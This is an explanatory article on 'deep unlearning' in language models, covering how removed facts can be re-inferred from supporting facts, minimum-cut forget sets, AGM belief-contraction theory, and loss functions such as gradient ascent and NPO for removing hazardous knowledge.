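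They trained four models with 1.3 billion to 8 billion weights on these facts, then tried to remove each of 55 family facts separately. None of the four unlearning methods reached a recall of 0.8 while keeping accuracy at 0.8. Gradient ascent, which continues training with the aim reversed, came closest. On Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, it kept 77 percent of the other facts when recall reached 0.8. It could remove the target alone with little damage, but deep unlearning of one fact sometimes required losing more than ten. Most of the facts lost as collateral were close to the target. On the two larger models, gradient ascent kept over 80 percent of the biographical facts but only about 60 percent of the family facts.

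These models are old and small, and the unlearning methods were given only the target fact, not the supporting facts about Xavier. The test therefore measured whether the supporting facts happened to disappear along with the target, and a method could do well only by luck or by damaging related knowledge indiscriminately. Wu and colleagues found that the larger models did better and suggested that they represent the connections between facts more fully, but didn't test that explanation. To remove the supporting facts reliably, a developer has to find them and put them in the forget set.

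### Facts that are evidence without being proof

Outside family trees, one fact often makes another likely without implying it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of removing the fact that a certain person runs a company. The model may retain the facts that she oversees its operations, attends board meetings and signs executive decisions. None of these alone proves that she runs the company, and no rule in the style of EDU-RELAT covers them, but few readers who saw all three would doubt it much.

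Wei and colleagues represent what a model knows as a knowledge graph, in which points stand for people or things and links stand for facts about how they are related. Each link carries a measure of how sure the model is. To obtain it, the researchers ask whether the fact is true, offer the answers "Yes", "No" and "Unknown", and correct the model's probabilities to match how often it is right. They then calculate the entropy:

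H = −(p_yes log₂ p_yes + p_no log₂ p_no + p_unknown log₂ p_unknown)

Entropy is 0 when the model puts all the probability on one answer, and 1 when it splits the probability evenly between two answers. The graph includes a fact if the model answers "Yes" and the entropy is at most 1.

The model has no index of its own facts, so Wei and colleagues took candidates from YAGO3-10, a public database with more than a million facts drawn largely from Wikipedia. They searched for chains of up to three facts leading from the target's subject to its object. A stronger language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then read the surviving facts and rated from 0 to 5 how confidently it could infer the target from them alone.

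The researchers compared this judge with three doctoral students on 50 targets. The average ratings agreed closely, so a low rating is good evidence that the target is hard to infer. But the students sometimes missed routes in graphs of 50 to 100 facts, and o4-mini sometimes missed an inference that took several steps, so a more patient adversary might still infer the target.

Wei and colleagues tried to remove 200 facts from each of two models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They scored unlearning on a scale where 1 means the target fact can no longer be inferred. In most settings, the score was at least 20 percent lower when the judge could see the supporting facts than when the test covered only the target. These percentages can be misleading because some methods had barely worked to begin with, and a fall from 0.027 to 0.007 counts as 74 percent. But the score also fell where unlearning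 had worked fairly well, such as from 0.715 to 0.516 with a method called SCRUB on Qwen2.5-7B.

In one case, the fact to be removed was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building complex in Toronto. Unlearning raised the entropy of that fact from 0.252 to 1.127, enough to count as forgotten. The model still retained, with less confidence than before, the facts that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judge could still infer the removed fact from these, but only as a reasonable guess and not as proof, which is why Wei and colleagues wanted a scale instead of a yes-or-no judgment.

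They also varied how sure the model had to be of a fact before it entered the graph. A stricter requirement left fewer supporting facts and made unlearning look more successful. A tester who ignores facts the model is less sure of will therefore overestimate how thoroughly the target fact was removed, because a few uncertain facts can together be enough to infer it.

### Search, check and cut

Wei and colleagues used their graph to grade removals that had already been made. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues used a similar graph to choose the forget set before removal. Their method, Deep Unlearning via Minimum Inferential Cuts (DUMIC), has three stages.

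The program starts its search with the subject of the target and prompts the model for related facts. If the target pair were Ron and Ginny Weasley, it would prompt the model about Ron and collect the names in the reply, perhaps Arthur, Harry and Hermione. For each name, it prompts the model for what relation, if any, connects that person to Ron. It then repeats the process from Arthur, Harry and the others until a chain reaches Ginny or the length limit.

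A reply rarely includes everything relevant that the model knows, so Wang and colleagues also look inside the network with the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activity in an intermediate layer into word probabilities. If "Molly" is fairly probable there but missing from the reply, the program adds the name to the candidates. Many decoded words are fragments or noise, so the program keeps at most three new names from each part of a reply and checks them in the same way as the other candidates.

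**Check.** A separate language model judges whether the facts in each chain support the target, using only those facts. This is necessary because a chain can connect two people without showing how they are related. Ron is Harry's friend and Harry marries Ginny, but these facts alone don't show that Ron is her brother. The program also discards facts that fail Wang and colleagues' multiple-choice test of what the model knows. The remaining chains, which they call supporting paths, make up the supporting graph.

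The program now looks for a set of facts whose removal would break every path from Ron to Ginny in this graph. Each fact's weight is the model's confidence in it, and the program picks the set with the lowest total weight. Computer scientists call this set a minimum cut and have known fast ways to find one for decades.

To see why the total matters, suppose the model has only these facts, with its confidence in each:

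- Ron and Bill are siblings: 0.9
- Bill and Ginny are siblings: 0.6
- Bill and Charlie are siblings: 0.7
- Charlie and Ginny are siblings: 0.5

Two paths lead from Ron to Ginny, one through Bill and the other through Bill and Charlie. Taking the lowest-weight fact on each path would remove the facts about Bill and Ginny (0.6) and Charlie and Ginny (0.5), for a total weight of 1.1. The minimum cut removes only the fact about Ron and Bill. That fact has the highest weight of any single fact, but both paths use it, so the total is only 0.9.

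DUMIC makes this calculation separately for each target. It chooses the supporting facts for one target jointly, but it doesn't look for a fact whose removal would help hide several targets. For example, removing Ron's parentage could help hide Ron's relation to both Ginny and Bill.

### What the cut saves

Wang and colleagues tested the method on two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-27B from Alibaba and Gemma4-31B from Google. To build a reference set, they had other language models extract 4,122 facts from the seven *Harry Potter* novels, then kept those that each tested model knew. They targeted the 100 known facts with the most supporting paths.

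They scored each path by its weakest fact, because following a path requires every fact on it. If the unlearned model gets any fact on the path wrong or answers "Unknown", the path scores 1. Otherwise, the score is the proportional fall in confidence in the weakest fact, so a drop from 0.8 to 0.6 scores 0.25. The forgetting score averages these path scores for each target, then averages across targets. It covers only the supporting paths, so it doesn't measure whether the model has forgotten the target itself.

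To measure collateral loss, they sampled 30 facts from the neighbourhood of each target and counted how many answers stayed the same. They tried five unlearning methods. The table gives the results for negative preference optimisation (NPO) combined with training on a retain set. NPO makes the unwanted answers less probable than they were in the original model. Reasoning is the score on 27 difficult tasks, for which the original models scored 0.814 (Gemma) and 0.900 (Qwen).

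| Model | Forget set | Items | Forgetting | Local answers unchanged | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | Targets alone | 100 | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.778 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and minimum cut | 232 | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.744 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and all supporting facts found | 639 | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.662 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets alone | 100 | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.880 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and minimum cut | 236 | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.886 |
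| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all supporting facts found | 616 | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.882 |

The cut seems worthwhile on Qwen, where it achieved most of the extra forgetting that came from removing every supporting fact and lost far less local knowledge. On Gemma it achieved only about a third of the extra forgetting, but removing every supporting fact was hardly a usable alternative, since it changed four out of five neighbouring answers. Removing them all with plain gradient ascent on Gemma was worse still, with both local knowledge and reasoning falling to zero. This damage would not have been visible from the forgetting score, which was a perfect 1, or from general knowledge measured on MMLU, which fell only from 0.760 to 0.738.

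The results also depend heavily on the unlearning method. With gradient ascent plus a retain term on Gemma, removing all the supporting facts produced less forgetting (0.208) than removing only the cut (0.491), and even removing the cut lowered the reasoning score from 0.814 to 0.590. A well-chosen forget set evidently doesn't make up for unstable training. When Wang and colleagues used LoRA, a lighter form of training that adjusts a small set of added weights, NPO with a retain term on Qwen scored −0.051 even when the cut was removed. A negative score means that confidence in the surviving paths rose enough to outweigh the loss from the broken ones.

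Choosing the right supporting facts helps, but part of the cut's advantage in the main comparison comes from training on more examples. Wang and colleagues checked this on Qwen by enlarging the targets-only forget set to 236 examples, the same number as in the cut. For NPO with a retain term, forgetting rose from 0.555 to 0.716, which is about half of the improvement that the table shows for the cut. The cut still produced more forgetting with all five methods, by 0.033 to 0.167, but it preserved less local knowledge every time.

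Forgetting also weakened as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, the average score across the five methods was 0.991 for 50 targets, 0.915 for 100 and 0.729 for 200. Gradient ascent fell less than average, from 0.992 to 0.841, while a simplified version of NPO fell from 0.996 to 0.485. The model may be unable to forget so many facts at once. The decline may also come from the choice of targets. Wang and colleagues ranked them by their number of supporting paths in the reference graph, so the targets added later differed from the earlier ones, and the search may have found a smaller share of their paths. Testing a random sample of targets at each size would distinguish between the two explanations.

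### Where the approach could fail

A cut can block only the paths that the search has found. On Gemma, the search found 1,376 valid paths, while a search of the reference graph found 2,794. On Qwen, the counts were 2,618 and 3,197. Without the Jacobian lens, the Gemma search found only 828. Even with the lens, it found no path for 7 percent of Gemma's targets, so the forget set for each of those could contain only the target itself. The missed paths may partly explain why the cut did worse on Gemma.

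A removal that changes 80 percent of the neighbouring answers will also break many paths that the search missed, so the score of 0.999 for removing everything doesn't show that the search found nearly every path. And the reference graph came from the novels, so it can't include paths that the model learned from films, fan sites or encyclopaedias.

A model can sometimes recover a removed fact without following a chain, for example by elimination. Suppose the identity of Wyatt's mother has been removed, but the model still contains the facts that she is one of three sisters and that two of them have no children. It could then infer that the third sister is his mother. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six forms of inference, including chains, elimination, and reasoning backwards from a consequence that turned out false. They removed facts from three models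 with six methods, then asked questions whose answers depended on the removed facts.

How much a model appeared to have forgotten varied widely with the form of the question. On Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent reduced accuracy by 83 percent on chains but only 33 percent on elimination, while another method, RMU, reduced it by 33 percent on chains and 81 percent on elimination. No single form was always the weak point, so a developer can't just add the hardest one to the test. Answering some of these questions also wouldn't reveal the target fact to a user. One asks on which continent a Frenchman held citizenship, and "Europe" doesn't identify France. Qian and colleagues show that a model may still be able to use a supposedly forgotten fact, which is a warning sign but not full recovery.

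Another problem is that the minimum cut weights each fact by the model's confidence in it, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is a proxy for how much losing the fact would matter. A bakery's model may be very sure that croissants contain butter and less sure which loaf contains sesame. If removing either fact would break a path, the minimum cut removes the sesame fact, although a customer with a sesame allergy needs it far more. The calculation would work equally well with weights that reflect usefulness, but somebody would have to supply them for every fact in the graph.

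The model's confidence in a fact also determines whether that fact enters the graph. DUMIC discards facts below its confidence threshold before making the cut, but Wei and colleagues found that facts the model holds with only partial confidence can still help someone infer a target. A looser filter would cover more of those routes, but it would also enlarge the graph and probably cause more collateral loss. The two papers share several authors, including Rongzhe Wei and Peizhi Niu, and Ruihan Wu worked on both the 2024 paper and the 2025 one, so the three papers' agreement that supporting facts matter does not amount to three independent findings.

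Families and novels are also unusually clear-cut subjects, because a sibling relation either holds or doesn't and the text of a novel is fixed. The links between pieces of everyday knowledge are often more ambiguous. *GONE* (2026), which tests unlearning along chains of facts such as a film's director and the director's country, reports its main results on Wikidata, a database of specific facts about named things. It uses ConceptNet, a collection of common-sense associations, only for secondary checks, because its ambiguous links make it hard to tell whether a chain of several steps is valid.

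Technical knowledge also includes quantities, conditions and procedures. How long a sourdough loaf should prove depends on the temperature, the flour and the strength of the starter, so a single fact such as "loaf, proving time, four hours" can't capture it. If the model loses one link in a chain of family relationships leading to Ginny, the chain breaks, because the model can't work out who a missing parent is by trying harder. But a baker who doesn't know the proving time can find it by baking three loaves with different proving times and seeing which one rises.

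## What does belief-change theory say about giving up several beliefs at once?

Long before anyone tried to remove facts from language models, logicians were asking a similar question about people. If a person stops believing something that her other beliefs imply, which of those others must she give up too? Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, illustrate the problem with someone who believes three things:

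- John was born in Portugal.
- Pedro was born in Massaguassú.
- John and Pedro are compatriots.

From these she infers that Massaguassú is in Portugal. If she then learns that it is in Brazil, she can't keep all three beliefs, but logic alone doesn't determine which one she should give up.

Most work on such problems builds on a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, whose initials give AGM theory its name. The theory describes how a rational person would give up a belief (contraction) or adopt a belief and drop whatever conflicts with it (revision). In *Effective AGM Belief Contraction*, Klumpp and Ribeiro (2024) treat contraction as the core of the theory, because a reasoner has to drop conflicting beliefs before she can add a new one.

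### Six conditions on giving up one belief

AGM theory represents a reasoner by her belief set K, which contains everything she believes and everything that follows from it. Cn(K) stands for all the consequences of K, so K = Cn(K). Logicians write K ÷ A for the belief set that remains after she gives up A. AGM theory requires K ÷ A to satisfy six basic conditions, called postulates.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
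|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ÷ A = Cn(K ÷ A) | The result contains everything that follows from it. |
| Inclusion | K ÷ A ⊆ K | The reasoner gains no new beliefs. |
| Vacuity | If A ∉ K, then K ÷ A = K | If she didn't believe A, nothing changes. |
| Success | If A ∉ Cn(∅), then A ∉ K ÷ A | A goes, unless it is a logical truth. |
| Recovery | K ⊆ Cn((K ÷ A) ∪ {A}) | Adding A back restores all her original beliefs. |
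| Extensionality | If Cn(A) = Cn(B), then K ÷ A = K ÷ B | Logically equivalent sentences give the same result. |

Cn(∅) is the set of logical truths, such as "it is raining or it isn't", which follow from no assumptions. No contraction can remove them, so the success postulate does not apply to them.

Closure and success together rule out a superficial removal. The remaining set contains everything that follows from it, so if A isn't in the set, A can't be inferred from it. Wu and colleagues set the same condition for deep unlearning, except that their list of family rules takes the place of logic.

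Recovery is one of the most debated postulates, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*. Suppose someone believes that Wyatt has a brother, and therefore that he has a sibling. She then finds a reason to doubt that he has any siblings and gives up both beliefs. Later she learns that he does have a sibling. Under recovery, she must again believe that he has a brother, although the sibling could equally be a sister. This happens because her original beliefs included "if Wyatt has a sibling, he has a brother", which follows from his having a brother, and recovery requires her to keep that sentence throughout. A developer removing hazardous knowledge would regard recovery as a defect, because teaching the model one removed fact would restore everything removed with it.

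### Belief sets and belief bases

A belief set is usually infinite, since even one belief has infinitely many consequences. Many logicians therefore work with a belief base, a set of sentences that need not include everything that follows from them. The reasoner believes whatever follows from the base and gives up beliefs by deleting sentences from it. She loses a derived belief once the remaining sentences no longer imply it.

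Two belief bases can have the same consequences and still give different results when a belief is removed. Suppose one baker's base contains "the loaf contains rye" and "the loaf contains honey". Another baker's base contains "the loaf contains rye" and "if the loaf contains rye, it contains honey". Both bakers believe that the loaf contains rye and honey. If each gives up the belief about rye, the first still believes the loaf contains honey, but the second doesn't, because she had inferred it from the belief about rye.

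Recovery doesn't hold for belief bases, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes. If a reasoner's base contains only "Wyatt has a brother", she has to delete that sentence to stop believing that Wyatt has a sibling. Adding "Wyatt has a sibling" later doesn't restore her belief that he has a brother.

The collections of facts used in deep unlearning resemble belief bases. A developer deletes listed facts and leaves the rules of inference fixed. Each of Wu and colleagues' facts joins two people or things by a relation, so their lists can't contain an "if" or an "or", and therefore can't include the conditional sentence that brought back Wyatt's brother.

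### Remainders and kernels

The postulates limit what a contraction may do but don't determine which beliefs to give up. Logicians choose in two main ways, starting either from what can stay or from what must be broken.

A remainder is a largest subset of K that doesn't imply the unwanted belief. If the three sentences about John and Pedro form a base, any two of them are a remainder, because all three together imply that Massaguassú is in Portugal but no two do. In the original AGM method, partial meet contraction, the reasoner selects one or more remainders and keeps only the sentences that appear in all of them. If she thinks the three pairs are equally good and selects them all, she keeps none of the sentences, because none appears in every pair.

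Wu and colleagues' minimal deep unlearning sets are the sets of facts a developer deletes when keeping a remainder. If U is a minimal deep unlearning set, then the facts outside it, X = K \ U, form a remainder. The target can't be derived from X, because removing U blocks every derivation, and X is as large as it can be, because putting back any part of U would make the target derivable again. The same argument in reverse shows that the facts outside any remainder form a minimal deep unlearning set. In the example of Camila, her husband Xavier and her child Wyatt, the list contained the target, the marriage and Wyatt's parentage. Its remainders are {marriage} and {parentage}, and deleting everything outside either one removes one of the two minimal sets already described.

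A cautious reasoner with no preference between the beliefs about the marriage and the parentage would give up both, but a developer can pick one. Nobody doubts either fact, and the only reason to remove one is to block an inference.

The method that starts from what must be broken is kernel contraction, which Sven Ove Hansson introduced in 1994. The marriage and the parentage in Camila's case form a kernel, since together they imply the target, and the reasoner must give up at least one member of every kernel. Fermé, Saez and Sanz (2003), in *Multiple Kernel Contraction*, write the rule as

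K ÷ A = K \ σ(K ⫫ A)

Here K ⫫ A is the collection of all kernels for A. The incision function σ picks the beliefs to give up. It may pick only beliefs that belong to some kernel, and it must pick at least one from each kernel. It can still pick more than necessary. In the earlier example, every path from Ron to Ginny ran through the fact that Ron and Bill are siblings. An incision could take both that fact and the fact that Bill and Ginny are siblings, although the first alone is enough. The incisions with no unnecessary beliefs are those where restoring any one belief would make A derivable, and they are again the minimal deep unlearning sets.

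### Entrenchment

To decide which member of a kernel goes, AGM theorists rank beliefs by epistemic entrenchment, meaning how reluctant the reasoner is to give each one up. They write A ≤ B if B is at least as entrenched as A. Fermé and Reis (2013), in *Epistemic Entrenchment-Based Multiple Contractions*, list five conditions on such a ranking:

- If A ≤ B and B ≤ C, then A ≤ C.
- If A implies B, then A ≤ B.
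- "A and B" is at least as entrenched as one of its two parts.
- Sentences that the reasoner doesn't believe rank lowest, provided her beliefs are consistent.
- Only logical truths rank highest.

The second condition holds because nobody can stop believing that Wyatt has a sibling while still believing that he has a brother, so the sibling belief can't be easier to give up than the brother belief. The third holds because she only has to drop A or B to stop believing "A and B", and she will drop whichever she minds losing less.

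Given a ranking, a reasoner who gives up A keeps a belief B only if "A or B" is strictly more entrenched than A. She must now allow that A may be false. If she still firmly believes that at least one of A and B is true, she would believe B even if A turned out to be false, so she has no reason to drop B.

Almeida and Casals point out that the theory gives little guidance on how to obtain an entrenchment ranking from users, data or experts. In DUMIC, Wang and colleagues use the model's confidence in each fact for this purpose. But they treat these confidences as penalties that can be added up, which an entrenchment ranking doesn't allow, and this difference matters once several targets must be removed.

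### Package and choice contraction

*A survey of multiple contractions* (Fuhrmann and Hansson, 1994) extends AGM theory from giving up one belief to giving up a set S of beliefs. Package contraction removes every member of S, so the remaining beliefs imply none of them. Choice contraction removes at least one member, so the remaining beliefs may still imply some members of S but not all.

Package contraction can't generally be reduced to giving up one compound sentence. If S is {A, B}, giving up "A and B" isn't enough, because the reasoner can do that by dropping A and keeping B. Giving up "A or B" removes both, since each implies it, but it can remove too much. Suppose a customer believes that a loaf contains sesame and that it contains poppy seeds, then learns that the baker sometimes leaves one of them out. She should stop being sure of either, but she can still believe that the loaf contains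 at least one of them. Chandler and Booth (2025) add in *Parallel Belief Contraction via Order Aggregation* that no other combination of A and B using "and", "or" and "not" works, a result they credit to Fuhrmann.

Here a rational person and a safety team may want different things. If a model has lost the facts that Wyatt's mother is Camila and that his guardian is Sloane, but keeps the fact that "Wyatt's mother is Camila or his guardian is Sloane", anyone who rules out the second can recover the first. For hazardous knowledge, the developer might prefer to remove the "or" sentence too.

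Giving up A and then B doesn't reproduce package contraction either, because the result can depend on the order. In a version of the Weasley example, the only supporting facts are the parentage of Ginny, Ron and Bill, and the harm from losing each is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. The developer wants to remove two targets, that Ron and Ginny are siblings and that Ron and Bill are siblings. For each target in turn, the developer deletes the supporting fact whose loss does the least harm.

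If she starts with Ron and Ginny, she deletes Ron's parentage. This also prevents anyone from inferring that Ron and Bill are siblings, so she can stop there, with a total penalty of 0.6. If she starts with Ron and Bill, she deletes Bill's parentage because it has a lower penalty than Ron's. She then has to delete Ron's parentage as well to deal with Ron and Ginny, for a total of 1.0.

Hansson (2010), in *Multiple and iterated contraction reduced to single-step single-sentence contraction*, found that the order of contractions unavoidably affects the result in the framework he studied. A sequence of contractions therefore can't treat two requests equally, and he takes this as a reason to prefer a single joint operation in many cases. A developer who wants only the best result could try every order, but ten targets already have more than 3.6 million orders.

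Choice contraction suits a capability that needs all its parts. If a model could do long division in only one way, losing any one component would remove the skill, and the developer could pick the component whose loss does the least harm. Reis, Fermé and Peppas (2016) explain in *Construction of system of spheres-based transitively relational partial meet multiple contractions* that, for a finite set, choice contraction is the same as giving up the single sentence that joins all the set's members with "and". So the difficulties with compound sentences affect only package contraction.

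Many capabilities have some parts that can be replaced. For example, repeated addition can replace the multiplication tables. Each sufficient combination of parts then acts like a kernel, and the developer has to remove at least one part from every combination. The comparison is limited because AGM theory is about sentences, and knowing how to calculate may not consist in believing any particular sentences.

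### Two targets and a shared fact

Choosing removals for all targets together can preserve more of a model's value than removing the targets one at a time, even in the best order. Suppose a developer wants to remove two targets, a and b, from a model that contains three facts, p, q and r. Together p and q imply a, and q and r imply b. The model doesn't store a or b separately, and nobody can infer them any other way, so each target disappears once its inference is blocked. Losing p reduces the model's value by 0.4, losing q by 0.9 and losing r by 0.6.

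The kernel for a is {p, q}, and the kernel for b is {q, r}. Handling the targets separately removes the member of each kernel with the lower penalty, p (0.4) and r (0.6), for a total of 1.0. But q belongs to both kernels, so removing q alone blocks both inferences with a penalty of 0.9. The table lists every removal that would satisfy package contraction.

| Facts removed | Facts kept | Cost |
|---|---|---|
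| q | p, r | 0.9 |
| p, r | q | 1.0 |
| p, q | r | 1.3 |
| q, r | p | 1.5 |
| p, q, r | none | 1.9 |

Removing q alone is minimal, and so is removing both p and r, because restoring any deleted fact would bring back a target. The choice between them therefore has to depend on how much is lost by each removal. Removing the targets one at a time doesn't help, whatever the order. A developer deletes p and then r when starting with a, or r and then p when starting with b, and never considers deleting q.

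An entrenchment ranking based on how much is lost by removing each fact would also lead to removing p and r, even though removing q alone would lose less. It would place p below r and r below q, so q would be the harder fact to give up in each kernel and would be kept both times. The ranking shows that q matters more than p and more than r, but it can't show that q matters less than the two together.

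The joint choice is better here only because removing q causes less loss than removing both p and r. If removing r caused a loss of 0.4, removing p and r would cause a total loss of 0.8 and would be the better choice. But the advantage of choosing jointly can grow quickly with the number of targets. If ten targets each depended on q and on one fact of their own whose removal caused a loss of 0.4, choosing separately would cause a total loss of 4.0, while removing q would still cause a loss of 0.9.

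In other cases, choosing separately removes a belief unnecessarily, however much each belief is worth. If we change the example so that q alone implies b, the developer still deletes p to block a and then q to block b, although deleting q alone would have blocked both. Fermé and colleagues' definition of a package kernel avoids this by counting only the smallest sets that imply at least one of the targets. Since {q} already implies b, {p, q} no longer counts as a kernel, and p is kept.

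DUMIC makes its cuts one target at a time, so it doesn't search for a fact like q. That search would be harder, because the minimum-cut problem is NP-hard with three or more pairs of points to separate. A developer with a hundred targets would probably need to accept an approximate answer.

Removing only q also makes both targets depend on a single removal. If the unlearning method fails on q, both targets are recoverable, whereas if it removes r but fails on p, only a is recoverable. A developer with an unreliable method might reasonably accept the extra 0.1 to remove p and r, or even remove all three.

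### Can a longer list of removals save a belief?

Logicians disagree about whether package contraction should be allowed to make the choice that saves p and r. On what Chandler and Booth call the intersective approach, the reasoner works out what she would keep after giving up each unwanted belief alone, then keeps only what appears in every one of those results:

K ÷ {A₁, …, Aₙ} = (K ÷ A₁) ∩ … ∩ (K ÷ Aₙ)

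In the example, giving up *a* alone leaves *q* and *r*, and giving up *b* alone leaves *p* and *q*. Only *q* is left in both cases, so *p* and *r* are removed, for a penalty of 1.0. DUMIC, which chooses cuts for each target separately and then merges them, has the same effect on the list of facts.

Wolfgang Spohn endorsed this approach in *Multiple contraction revisited* (2010), where it follows from his theory of ranked beliefs. Chandler and Booth defend it by comparison with a standard account of giving up one belief. On that account, to stop believing A is to take seriously the possibility that A is false, so the reasoner should drop exactly the beliefs she would lose if she came to think A false. By analogy, when she gives up several beliefs, she should work out what she would lose for each belief in this way and drop exactly those beliefs combined.

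The approach also provably preserves much of AGM theory. If the single contractions satisfy the six basic postulates, the joint contraction satisfies natural extensions of all six. The same holds for two further AGM postulates, which govern how a reasoner gives up "A and B".

Fuhrmann and Hansson reject the intersective approach because it entails a monotonicity principle:

If S₁ ⊆ S₂, then K ÷ S₂ ⊆ K ÷ S₁

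Under monotonicity, adding an item to the list of beliefs to be given up can never save a belief that the shorter list would have removed. The joint removal with the smallest loss violates this principle, because it removes p when a is the only target but removes q and keeps p when b is added. Fuhrmann and Hansson's construction also permits results like this. According to Chandler and Booth, Spohn replies that the construction satisfies only very weak principles, and that its conflict with monotonicity counts for little until someone explains why package contraction shouldn't satisfy stronger ones.

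Chandler and Booth also attack a principle that Fuhrmann and Hansson put forward very tentatively. According to this principle, if giving up some beliefs already removes certain others, then adding those others to the list of beliefs to give up shouldn't remove anything more. Imagine someone who believes that Alfred and Barry are both guilty. If she gave up only her belief in Barry's guilt, she would lose her belief in Alfred's too, but she would still believe that if Barry is guilty, so is Alfred. If she set out to give up both beliefs, she would have to allow that Barry might be guilty and Alfred innocent, so she would lose this conditional belief as well.

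The example is convincing for a person weighing evidence, but it depends on an "if" sentence that the fact lists in deep unlearning can't express. The principle seems right for a developer deleting facts at the lowest total cost. If the lowest-cost removal for one target also removes another, adding the second target to the list can't make a lower-cost removal available. With the Weasley costs, the intersective approach departs from this principle. Blocking the inference about Ron and Ginny removes Ron's parentage, and blocking the one about Ron and Bill, considered alone, removes Bill's. The intersective approach therefore gives up both, although removing Ron's parentage is enough to block both inferences.

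Monotonicity makes sense when the reasoner is responding to doubt. If she has dropped p because she doubts a, a further doubt about b gives her no reason to trust p again. A developer removes p only because it helps someone infer a, not because she doubts it, and once q is gone, p no longer helps. This supports Fuhrmann and Hansson's side for choosing a forget set, at least when the developer knows all the requests before she starts.

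Monotonicity becomes more attractive when requests arrive one after another, because the developer may not be able to undo an earlier removal. Suppose she has already removed p and is then asked to remove b. Switching to the plan with the lower total would mean restoring p, either by retraining the model on it or by returning to a copy saved before the first removal. If she can do neither, removing r, which adds 0.6 to the total, is better than removing q, which adds 0.9.

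### What a computer can work out

Defining package contraction doesn't guarantee that any program can compute it. Klumpp and Ribeiro show that, even for a single unwanted belief, computability depends on how much the reasoner's language can express. In a finitary logic, which has only finitely many sentences with different meanings, a program can always compute an AGM contraction, since it could in principle store the answer for every case. Other logics have infinitely many such sentences. In a language for talking about time, for example, "Mauricio swims tomorrow", "Mauricio swims in two days" and so on are all different claims.

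Klumpp and Ribeiro prove that, for a broad class of these richer logics, whenever a belief set contains infinitely many sentences with different meanings, some ways of contracting it satisfy every AGM postulate but are uncomputable. For these contractions, no program could give the right result for every belief the reasoner might want to give up.

The proof works by counting. Any such belief set contains an infinite list of sentences, no two of which can both be false, like "the number isn't 0", "the number isn't 1" and "the number isn't 2". Klumpp and Ribeiro show how to turn each ordering of that list into a different rational way of giving up beliefs. An infinite list has more orderings than there are computer programs, so some of these ways of giving up beliefs have no program that computes them.

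Klumpp and Ribeiro also construct a large family of computable contractions for a widely used logic of time. But they show that restricting which belief sets the reasoner may hold still leaves uncomputable contractions unless each belief set contains only finitely many different claims.

Researchers have tested deep unlearning on a finite list of facts about a hundred invented people, so the result doesn't affect those tests. It could apply to knowledge about quantities, such as how long dough should prove at every possible temperature, though even there a developer needs only one method that works. Speed is the more immediate obstacle. Almeida and Casals note that AGM revision is generally co-NP-complete, so no known exact method stays fast in the worst case. Faster approximations exist, but they say researchers still don't understand well how these relate to the theory's guarantees.

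## How is a whole body of hazardous knowledge unlearned at once?

The theory of contraction starts from beliefs that someone can list and rank, but a developer who wants a model to forget both biology and computer security has only sample documents from each field. What the model forgets depends on her training method and on how she weighs forgetting each field against keeping everything else.

### One objective for several fields

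For two fields, training tries to make this sum small:

cost = a₁ × (biology forget loss) + a₂ × (cybersecurity forget loss) + b × (retain loss)

Raising a₁ removes hazardous biology knowledge more thoroughly, but it also damages more harmless knowledge and removes less of the hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Raising b protects harmless knowledge but leaves more of both hazards in place. According to *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026), the retain loss only indirectly limits the damage that lowering a forget loss can do.

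Good settings don't carry over from one model to another. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) let a program adjust the multiplier on the retain loss during training. The multiplier settled at 0.41 for one model and 78 for another, though both have about 7 billion weights.

Minimizing a sum of losses is also a weaker requirement than package contraction, which requires every item to be removed. Suppose one set of weights leaves a biology loss of 0.1 and a cybersecurity loss of 0.9, while another leaves 0.55 for each. With equal multipliers and the same retain loss, training favors the first set because its two losses add up to 1.0 instead of 1.1, even though that model keeps almost all of its cybersecurity knowledge. A developer who needs both fields removed has to check each one separately and raise the multiplier on the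 one with more knowledge left.

### Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU

Gradient ascent uses the simplest forget loss:

forget loss = average of log p(unwanted answer)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the answer. Log p has no lower limit, so training can always reduce the loss further: it is about −0.1 when p is 0.9, −4.6 when p is 0.01, and −13.8 when p is one in a million. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so answers the model has already nearly unlearned get extra weight.

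In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to make a small Llama model forget a group of invented authors. When they then asked it what one author's parents did for a living, the model repeated the word "always" over and over. This counted as perfect forgetting on the usual automatic metrics because the reply had nothing in common with the original answer. Adding a retain loss, which gives the method known as gradient difference, helps somewhat, but the ascent term still tends to dominate.

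Negative preference optimisation (NPO) compares the new probability with the original one:

forget loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (p_new / p_old)^β)

β controls how smoothly the pressure changes. This loss can't fall below zero, and its gradient is the gradient from gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r is p_new / p_old. With β at 1, the multiplier starts at 1 and drops to 0.18 when the answer has a tenth of its original probability, and to 0.02 at a hundredth. In a joint run, this should stop a field that the model forgets quickly from dominating the training.

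NPO fails less noticeably, by suppressing one wording of an answer and leaving another. Suppose a model gives "in Ajaccio" a probability of 0.90 as Napoleon's birthplace and "in the capital of Corsica" 0.04. If training cuts the first to 0.05, the other 0.85 must move to other answers, because probabilities add up to 1. Much of it may go to "in the capital of Corsica", which identifies the same town. Li, Wang and colleagues call this the squeezing effect. In one of their examples, a model was trained to forget which language an invented author writes in. The probability of the original wording fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still replied that she "mainly writes in English".

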